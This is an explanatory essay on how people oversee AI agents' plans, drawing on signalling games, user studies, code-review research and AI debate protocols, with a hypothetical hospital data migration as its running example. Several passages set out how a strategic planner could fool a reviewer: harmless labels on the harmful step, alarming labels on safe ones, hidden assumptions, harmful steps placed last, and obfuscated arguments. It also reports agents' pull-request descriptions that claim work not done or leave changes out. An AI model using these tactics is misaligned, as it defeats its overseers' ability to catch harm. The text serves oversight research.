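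Receivers could have used their control better. An earlier version of the paper, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), compares several strategies against the claims that senders actually made with the threshold of 11. In each of the first three, the receiver accepts if the sender claims a good hand and the checked claim is true:

- Checking the lower claim would have earned 0.75 points per round.
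- Checking at random would have earned 0.79.
- Checking the higher claim would have earned 0.83.
- Checking the higher claim and also requiring a value of at least 7 would have earned 0.85.

The last strategy comes within 1 percent of the best possible result. Even if senders adapted to it perfectly, receivers would earn 0.81, compared with about 0.73 if they checked at random. Receivers therefore had more to gain from judging what they saw strictly than from being unpredictable.

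Burdea and colleagues caution that giving up control may hurt the receiver more in other settings, especially where the claims and evidence are more complex. In theory, the receiver also has a reason to keep control, because even the worst equilibrium is better for them than seeing no card when they choose, but no better than that when the sender chooses.

### From two cards to 200 steps

Letting the planner choose is hardest to justify when one bad step can ruin a plan. A high card makes a high total more likely, but a well-written archiving step is little evidence of whether another step deletes the archive. If one step in a 200-step plan is harmful, a strategic planner can show the reviewer any of the other 199.

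Approving a bad plan is also worse than rejecting a good one. In the example with two scores, suppose it is 20 times as bad. If the planner chooses which score to show, the reviewer's best threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.95, and the reviewer then rejects 83 percent of good plans. One favourable fact chosen by the planner is too little evidence when the stakes are this high.

These models also assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants. Carroll and Egorov's receiver doesn't need to know how common each type of sender is, but does need to know how much the sender gains from each impression it makes. The participants in Nottingham knew each other's payoffs from the instructions. A reviewer can reasonably assume that a planner wants approval, but the planner's training may also have rewarded speed or short plans. If the reviewer is wrong about the planner's incentives, the checking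 probabilities meant to make honesty worthwhile may not do so.

In the main versions of all these models, a check always reveals the true value, such as the 7 on a card. Opening step 147 of a plan, however, shows the reviewer its exact text but may not show whether the files it deletes exist anywhere else. Carroll and Egorov found that rules that punish every mismatch fail when checks are noisy. In an example with a little noise, the receiver could still learn almost everything by letting the sender choose the probability of each test, as the job candidate did.

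The sender in these models knows every fact, while a fallible planner may describe a step wrongly in good faith. A rule that assumes the worst after any mismatch would punish this planner as harshly as a liar. The job candidate's test penalizes a small mistake less. If he believes his mathematics score is 0.6 but it is 0.57, he still reports 0.75. After a mathematics test, the firm infers a total of 0.76, very close to the true 0.77.

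## How well people find errors by opening steps themselves

A reviewer with time for 20 steps has more freedom than the receivers in those games, most of whom could check only one fact. They can skim the plan, open whatever looks risky and let what they find guide the next choice. In a committed plan, drill-down works like this:

1. The reviewer reads the one-line description of a collapsed step or group.
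2. They judge how likely it is to hide a problem and how much damage that problem could do.
3. If it looks risky enough, they open it. Otherwise they move on.
4. They read what appears and judge any further collapsed steps in the same way.
5. When they have used up their reading budget, they approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes.

It's better to skim all the descriptions before opening any steps. In the hospital's plan, "retire the old storage" comes last, so a reviewer who opens every doubtful step before it may have no budget left to open it.

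### What a good description is worth

Suppose the hospital's reviewer can skim all 200 descriptions with little effort, read 20 steps in full and recognize any mistake in a step they read. The fallible planner's four mistakes fall at random, so each step has a 2 percent chance of containing one. Reading an irreversible step prevents an expected damage of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, while reading a reversible step prevents only $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$. The reviewer should start with the irreversible steps, but has to identify them from their descriptions.

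| What the descriptions do | Irreversible steps read, on average | Expected damage prevented, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify all ten irreversible steps | 10 | 21 |
| Identify five of the ten | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Give no clue | 1 | 3.9 |
| Make 20 reversible steps look the most dangerous | 0 | 2 |

Descriptions can show which steps would do serious harm if they were wrong, but they rarely show which ones are wrong. A fallible planner would have corrected any mistake it had detected. If its plan rests on the false assumption that every scan has a second copy, it may describe deleting scans as "remove duplicate scans", which repeats the error.

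A strategic planner can deliberately cause the result in the last row of the table without writing a false description. It describes 20 safe steps in alarming words, such as "delete the temporary tables" and "overwrite the test database", and calls the harmful step "tidy up after the move". A reviewer who opens the 20 most alarming steps finds nothing wrong, and the damage is 100.

### Errors that were on the screen

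*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in a record whose steps they can open. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. The interface lists the agent's planned steps, actions and screenshots, and users can collapse a step to replace its actions with a summary. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had experience with agents. They mostly reviewed work the agent had done, not plans, but like plan reviewers they had to choose what to open.

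In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, yet 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result:

- **Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order.** One of nine attempts failed. The log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.
- **Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file.** Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to a section of appetizers.
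- **Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium.** Ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

One participant said they started with the summary and opened the details if they saw signs of inaccuracy. An estimated ticket price gives no such sign, because it looks like any other price. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

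### Why a reasonable process misled people

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what the agent had assumed and what had to be true for the answer to be correct. With each type of summary, participants judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

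They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. The gap between the best and worst summaries is six of 23 judgments, and some of it may reflect task difficulty, because each summary came with different tasks. They also took the longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

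The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. Capable agents usually produce sensible outlines, so a reviewer learns little from one about how well the agent carried out each step. As a hypothetical example, if 95 percent of correct runs and 85 percent of wrong ones had a sensible outline, seeing one should raise a reviewer's confidence that the run is correct from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

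An outline can still expose a missing step. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level detail. The hospital's reviewer might notice if the plan had no step for verifying the copied scans, but a step labeled "verify the copied scans" looks the same whether the command checks every file or only the first hundred.

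### A faster search with the same misses

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met or unmet by the agent and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

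| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when participants found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but the published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new one led to two more correct judgments only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer.

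The marks may have contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers made them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. A reviewer who uses a planner's descriptions to decide which steps to open can be misled in the same way.

Samples of 12 are too small to show how much the new interface helps or harms. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the one for speed includes the possibility of no effect. The rise in misplaced confidence is based on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its interval barely excludes zero. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

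The studies are stronger evidence that experienced users miss errors even when they can open the details with one click. In the third study, they missed 22 of 48 wrong answers, although they could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves. The hospital's reviewer, however, can't check "retire the old storage" by trying it out.

### What people read at work

Studies of everyday practice suggest that most reviewers read less than these participants did. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Some put a lot of work into drafting plans with the agent, then assumed the agent had followed them. One looked at the plan and the result but said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Agents often depart from their plans, so this trust is risky.

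The developers often checked finished work by skimming a summary, function names or the agent's reasoning, then looking into anything odd. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They tended to trust the agent and check least when they didn't know the programming language or library, which is also when they were least able to spot a mistake. But one developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most of the jobs they delegated were small.

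Interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also skipped some of the agent's reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention, and they adjusted their scrutiny to the risk, the complexity of the task and the time available. One felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Adjusting scrutiny to risk is a sensible way to save time if people can tell which tasks are risky.

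Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users reject very few requests for single actions, but most requests are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

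Anthropic published these results to support a change that replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Reviewers who choose to open a step may also read it more carefully than people who want to get past an interruption. But if the hospital's reviewer recognized only 13.6 percent of the mistakes they read, even perfect descriptions would let them prevent 3 of the 39 units of expected damage, instead of 21.

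### Plans that people could edit

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell that their judgment was needed. A plan may therefore do more to prevent problematic actions than to help a reviewer recognize them.

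The study by He and colleagues shows that flawed plans can be hard to recognize. The published rates imply that the 127 participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and about 13 percent of the sound ones. Some of their trust in the flawed plans was reasonable, because the agent succeeded 78 and 44 percent of the time when it carried out two of these plans without human involvement.

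The third flawed plan, for a currency exchange, put two transactions in one step. When participants couldn't edit the plan, the agent always dropped one of the transactions, yet only 11–20 percent of those participants distrusted the plan. Letting people edit it raised the success rate from zero to 10–13 percent. On an alarm-setting task with a sound plan, however, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent.

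### Knowledge that the planner lacks

People did better when they could compare a specific choice with what they wanted. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting users supervise each step raised the success rate from 3–6 percent to 22–23 percent. Most attempts still failed, but users corrected an error they couldn't have found in the plan.

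The hospital's reviewer may know that the radiology department still opens scans directly from the old storage, or that billing runs on the night of the move. A planner with access only to the databases may lack this information. Knowing such facts can lead the reviewer to open a step that looks routine to everyone else, such as "switch users to the new system". A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) still reviewed work that agents had already checked several times, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

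But the reviewer can use this knowledge only if the description hints at the relevant detail. In the aquarium task, local residents could ask for a different price. Participants knew where they lived, but only two of the twelve noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't residents. Participants in the later Magentic-UI studies liked having the agent's assumptions in a list. The hospital could require such a list too. A fallible planner might then write "assumes nobody uses the old storage after Friday", which the reviewer would know is false.

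A strategic planner would leave that assumption out or hide it among 30 harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, where harmless-looking summaries exploit people's tendency to trust automated systems. Local knowledge may not help the reviewer, because the planner can choose a harmful step that looks routine even to someone who knows the hospital well.

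The reviewer can rely less on descriptions by choosing steps according to what their commands can do. The hospital's software could list every step whose command can delete or overwrite data, however the planner describes it. If the list included all ten irreversible steps and few others, the reviewer could read them all, and a strategic planner that expected the reviewer to recognize the harm would have to settle for a reversible step. If the list included 80 steps, the reviewer would again have to pick 20 of them, probably by their descriptions. A reviewer who reads steps one at a time can also miss harm that arises only from a combination, as with steps 31 and 147.

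## Code review: author descriptions and the size of a change

In code review, a long-standing practice in software development, a developer submits a change to some files with a short description of what it does and why. A colleague reads the description and as many of the changed lines as they like, then approves the change, rejects it or asks for revisions. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, such a submission is called a pull request, and approval usually leads to a merge, which adds the change to the project.

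Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe how this works at Google:

1. The author makes the change, compares the old and new versions, and sees warnings from automatic checks.
2. The author sends the change to one or more reviewers.
3. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on them.
4. The author answers the comments or revises the change.
5. A reviewer approves the change, and the author adds it to the shared code.

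An early employee told the researchers that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a bonus. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) similarly found that most problems fixed in review concern how easy the code will be to change later. Of 44 Google developers who answered questions about a recent review, only two said the comments had found a bug. Counts of comments and defects therefore include many problems far less serious than a deleted set of scans.

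### How much to review at once

The best-known advice on the size of a change comes from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. It studied reviews at Cisco in a project that ended in 2006. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers had carried out 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months, using Smart Bear's tool. According to the company's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines, and almost none when it covered more than 400.

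Smart Bear's own article on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once. It gives the study's conclusions but not the statistical methods, which are in the company's book. The blogger Mike Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, thought the study read a bit like a sales pitch.

Smart Bear counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the fall in density could have more than one cause. Reviewers may run out of time or attention. Jack Ganssle, who reviewed Smart Bear's book, notes that Cisco's engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. If a reviewer reads 300 lines of a 1,200-line change carefully and finds nothing in the rest, the density is about a quarter of what it would be for a 300-line change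 with the same number of defects found.

Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with. Sadowski and colleagues found that the number of comments per change at Google rose with size to a peak of 12.5 at about 1,250 lines, then fell. They note that larger changes often contain automatically generated code or large deletions, which give reviewers less to comment on.

If lack of time is the problem, splitting a 1,200-line change into four reviews helps only if the reviewer gets more time in total. Researchers could measure the effect of size itself by randomly giving some reviewers a whole change and others the same change in parts, with equal total time. The Cisco and Google studies only compared changes that already differed in size.

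Code changes at Google are usually small. Across about 9 million changes between 2014 and 2016, the median was 24 lines, and about 90 percent touched fewer than ten files. Authors waited a median of less than an hour for the first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS projects. But Google also expects quick replies and usually requires only one reviewer, so small changes may explain only part of its speed. A quick approval is also weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer read the change.

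In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for a connection between size and later bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. By this measure, more than 60 percent of files had a missed bug when the pull request contained two or three files, 35 percent when it contained ten, and more than 59 percent when it contained over 20.

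This is weak evidence against small changes. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' messages, and a later fix may address something the earlier reviewer never saw. Files with many problems may also receive a series of small patches, which would make small pull requests look risky. The association was also weak (Cramér's V of 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1).

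Rahman and colleagues also found that each extra file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7 percent. If that rate is constant, the odds in a ten-file pull request are $0.913^8 \approx 0.48$ times those in a two-file one. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, but the comments may still have helped, since reviewers may comment most on files that were already the riskiest.

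### Descriptions and preparation

An author can use the description to explain what the reviewer can't learn from the code. Developers at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that reviews went wrong when the reviewer didn't know the reason for a change, for example whether it was an urgent repair or an optional improvement.

Descriptions also influence what reviewers open first. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, but according to Rahman and colleagues, *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found that 44.6 percent of reviewers departed from that order, often starting with the largest changes, with tests or with files related to the description. An author can therefore draw attention to a file by mentioning it. This helps if the author knows where the difficulty lies, but a dishonest author can direct reviewers to a harmless file.

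The Cisco study also reported fewer defects in changes whose authors had annotated the code before review. Ganssle suggests that explaining code makes authors think harder and find their own mistakes, but he says the book doesn't make clear what "annotates" means. Careful authors may simply be more likely to annotate, or annotations may reassure reviewers, who then find fewer of the remaining defects. A fallible planner might well correct some mistakes if it had to explain each step before submitting the plan, but the Cisco figures can't show how much of the drop in reported defects came from better code and how much from less critical reading.

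### The first file and the last

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. They analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that later files received fewer comments (rank correlation −0.20). This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. Files late in the alphabet could still have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

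Researchers asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change with five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions, with these two files in opposite positions. One bug was a corner case in which the code left out level 2 from a discount that the documentation promised to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program continue into the wrong set of instructions.

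| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

The paper reports 64 percent lower odds of finding the corner-case bug. The share of participants who found it fell by 25 percentage points, or about two fifths. The difference for the missing break could easily be due to chance.

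Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the bugs took different amounts of effort to find. To find the corner case, a reviewer had to read the documentation and compare it with the code, whereas many programmers recognize a missing break on sight. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, position matters most for errors that a plan's reviewer has to find by comparing a description with the details beneath it.

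Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when the researchers revealed the bugs, 73 percent of participants said the file's position had not influenced whether they found the corner case, and reviewers who don't notice the effect are unlikely to correct for it.

The researchers moved the bugs by renaming the files, and any author could easily exploit alphabetical order the same way.

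### Comments the reviewer can already see

Reviewers often see their colleagues' earlier comments. A comment about one kind of bug might help a reviewer find more of the same kind, or distract them from everything else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested this in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020) with 85 developers and two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. Some participants saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs, while the others saw no comment.

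In one change, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which can crash a program. Developers rarely look for this bug when the value comes from another part of the program, because they expect that part to check it. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug in the comment | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
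|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Same type | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Missing check | Other type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Corner case | Other type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the missing check raised the odds of finding the second missing check by a factor of 12 (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 68). None of the other three differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from others. But the samples are too small to rule out distraction. Of the participants who saw a comment about the missing check, 67 percent found the other type of bug, compared with 82 percent of those who saw no comment.

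In a plan review, the hospital could use such reminders to bring up dangers that reviewers seldom consider. A reminder at one step to check for another copy of the data might lead the reviewer to check for one at later steps too. The comments in this experiment were correct and came from another reviewer. A strategic planner would choose comments that suit itself, and the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would respond to those.

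### When an AI agent writes the pull request

AI agents now submit pull requests and write the descriptions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 such requests from five agents. The researchers scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 406 requests (1.7 percent) had a serious mismatch between description and code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

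The true rate is probably higher. In a check against 600 requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, the score caught 55 percent of the serious mismatches, and 74 percent of the requests it flagged were mismatched. If those proportions held for the whole collection, about 550 requests, or 2.4 percent, would have a serious mismatch. The score also relies on crude signs, so a description of suitable length that mentioned the right kinds of file but left out one deletion would probably pass. The rate is far below the rate of misleading claims in agents' final reports, but the two measures have little in common.

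Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22 percent it left out significant changes, and in 18.8 percent it was generic or unfinished. The omissions are the most worrying for a plan's reviewer, who can look for a promised step and find it missing but has no reason to look for a step that nobody mentioned.

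Developers accepted 28.3 percent of the requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80 percent of the rest. The accepted requests with a mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the other accepted requests. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from one agent, Copilot, so it may not show that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject them. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and developers accepted only 8 of those 234. Without Copilot, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62 percent for mismatched requests and 82 percent for the rest.

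Some of the rejected requests may have been abandoned drafts, which reviewers could close because they were empty, without detecting a misleading description. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the study is observational, and an agent that struggles with a task may produce both poor code and a poor description.

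The reviewer may now be an AI system, which the author's wording can also influence. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the framing of a description can make AI reviewers miss known security flaws, and that withholding the description can restore all the relevant detections. An AI reviewer still needs to know a change's purpose to judge whether the change achieves it, so it could examine the code alone first and then compare it with the description.

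### Applying this to plans

The hospital could follow Google's example and split its plan into ten approvals of 20 steps each, but the reviewer would read more of the plan only if they had more time in total. Smaller approvals can also separate steps that are harmful only in combination, such as leaving some scans uncopied and later erasing the old storage. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment that linked reviewers' working memory to their success at finding defects spread across several places. Reviewers who approve the two steps on different days would have even more to remember, so the later approval should show which earlier steps it depends on.

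The planner shouldn't control the order in which the reviewer reads the steps. Suppose reviewers found a harmful step as often as they found the corner case. If a strategic planner put that step last, reviewers would have a 36 percent chance of finding it. Software that put it first or last at random would raise this to about 48 percent, and software that always put the most dangerous steps first would raise it to 61 percent. The reviewer can read the irreversible steps first even though the agent will carry them out last.

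Software should also compare each heading with the steps below it. It could flag a heading about verification if no step verifies anything, or one with no mention of deletion if a step deletes files. These checks would catch many careless descriptions. A strategic planner could still pass them with a vague heading, so the reviewer would have to read what the step deletes.

The biggest difference between code and plans is that developers can run code before they approve it. At Google, automatic tests run before a change enters the shared code, and a developer has to explicitly override a failed check to proceed. If a bad change gets through, developers can often restore the previous version. The hospital can also rehearse the copying steps on a duplicate database and "retire the old storage" on a stand-in, but rehearsing the retirement won't reveal whether the real storage holds the only copy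 of some scans.

Tests can also make reviewers less careful. Some of Spadini and colleagues' participants said they had missed a bug because they assumed the tests covered every corner case. A successful rehearsal of the copying steps could likewise persuade the hospital's reviewer that the whole plan is safe, even though the rehearsal did not include the deletion on the real storage.

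## An opposing AI that points to the flaw, and arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A code reviewer has to find a bug before judging it, and an AI could help find it. Suppose one AI defends a 200-step plan and another is rewarded for showing that the plan is bad. The second AI then has a reason to read every step and tell the reviewer which one to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly.

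### How a dispute moves down the tree

A debate about the hospital's plan could go like this:

1. The defender, which may be the planner itself, claims that the move will destroy no patient data. It supports this with ten claims, one for each group of steps.
2. The opponent names the claim it considers false, such as "retiring the old storage destroys nothing".
3. The defender supports that claim with one claim for each of the 20 steps in the group.
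4. The opponent names step 147.
5. The reviewer reads step 147 and decides which side is right about it, which settles the debate.

The planner and the opposing AI are in a zero-sum game, so the opponent loses if it points to a sound step as the flaw and the reviewer judges that step correctly. A strategic planner gains nothing by hiding a harmful step under a dull heading, because the opponent reads the dull parts too.

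*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a large code change. The opponent says one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects to one library call. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

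### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues work out how much of a debate the judge has to read to decide a yes-or-no question about an input of $n$ bits. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, across the input and the debaters' messages, so that an honest debater can guarantee the right verdict whatever the opponent does. Message bits the judge doesn't read don't count.

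Suppose a circuit of $s$ gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Then the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The defender writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent writes the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the values of the gate and its inputs, which takes three more. A wrong final answer requires at least one wrong gate, so an opponent facing a false claim always has one to name. A computation with about a million gates costs the judge 23 bits, and one with a trillion gates costs 43.

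The researchers also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. This is a minimum, and the upper bound allows a multiple of it for harder problems, although the paper's conclusion gives around 20 however hard the problem is. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to $\log n$ for every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, even if the computation would take far too long to check directly.

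Naming one of the hospital's 200 steps takes only 8 bits, so the reviewer spends almost all their time reading the step and whatever it depends on. The theory leaves out that work, even though a single step contains many bits and judging it may require knowledge of the hospital.

The result also depends on the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the wrong gate. The researchers leave open whether the judge's workload stays this low when the debaters' computing power is limited.

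### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as how icebergs behave or how a ball on a string moves. The researchers accepted as judges only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

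The trials exposed several dishonest tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to counter most of them. In one tactic, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but together gave a false impression. The revised rules also let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. At the hospital, the opponent could then attack steps 31 and 147 as a pair, even though each looks reasonable alone.

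The researchers found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with many claims. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one claim must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each claim has a small chance of being false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

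They show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that is equally likely to be true or false and makes two claims:

- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If $A$ is true, it is the second, because $F$ is false; otherwise it is the first. Anyone who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can split both claims again with new statements, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ claims, each with a $1/2^k$ chance of being the false one. Seven rounds give 128 claims, each more than 99 percent likely to be true.

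Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use a more concrete example from number theory. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one range contains a factor, but identifying that range would mean factoring the number.

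Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain why finding factors is so hard. The physics arguments were harder to expose because honest arguments resembled them. Nearly every claim in an obfuscated argument is correct, as is every claim a judge opens in an honest one. Honest arguments could also be large, and two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the lowest level, the debaters' probabilities for a claim differed by at most about 4 percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

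### A hundred claims at 99 percent

Suppose the hospital can safely erase the old storage only if 100 smaller claims are true. Each says that scans from one type of machine open correctly in the new system. Each has a 1 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, and neither the planner nor the opponent can say which are false. The probability that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

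A reviewer who checks 20 of the 100 claims has an 82 percent chance of finding them all sound. If they are, the chance that the other 80 are also sound is $0.99^{80}$, or about 45 percent. The reviewer has then reached the reading limit, and confidence in the plan has risen by only 8 percentage points. To be 90 percent sure of the plan, the reviewer would have to confirm 90 of the claims.

The figure of 37 percent depends on the errors being independent. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, exactly one claim is false, so the argument certainly fails, even though each claim looks about 99 percent likely to be true. But all 100 claims might instead depend on one conversion program with a 1 percent chance of being broken, in which case there is a 99 percent chance that they all hold. A separate probability for each claim can't distinguish these cases. Barnes and Christiano therefore had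 debaters estimate each claim's probability on the assumption that the other side's earlier answers were correct.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the false claim, but has to say how likely each claim is to be true. They call the defender the prover and the opponent the estimator. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

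1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Software uses these probabilities to draw a true-or-false answer for each subclaim, then works out whether the answers make the larger claim true.
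5. The prover wins or loses points depending on how the result compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
7. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim, and that judgment replaces the software's draw.

If the estimator gave a claim the probability $p$, the prover scores

$$s\,(v - p)$$

multiplied by a stake that grows at each level down. Here $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and $s$ is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it called it about right. The estimator scores the opposite. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability.

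Consider the 100 claims again, with exactly one of them false and neither side aware of which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick a claim and picks the false one only 1 percent of the time, so the dishonest defender wins 99 percent of debates. In the new version, the estimator gives every claim a probability of 0.99. If the prover picks a claim and says "too low", its average score is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

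The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". It hid the flaw from the estimator but can't benefit from it, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

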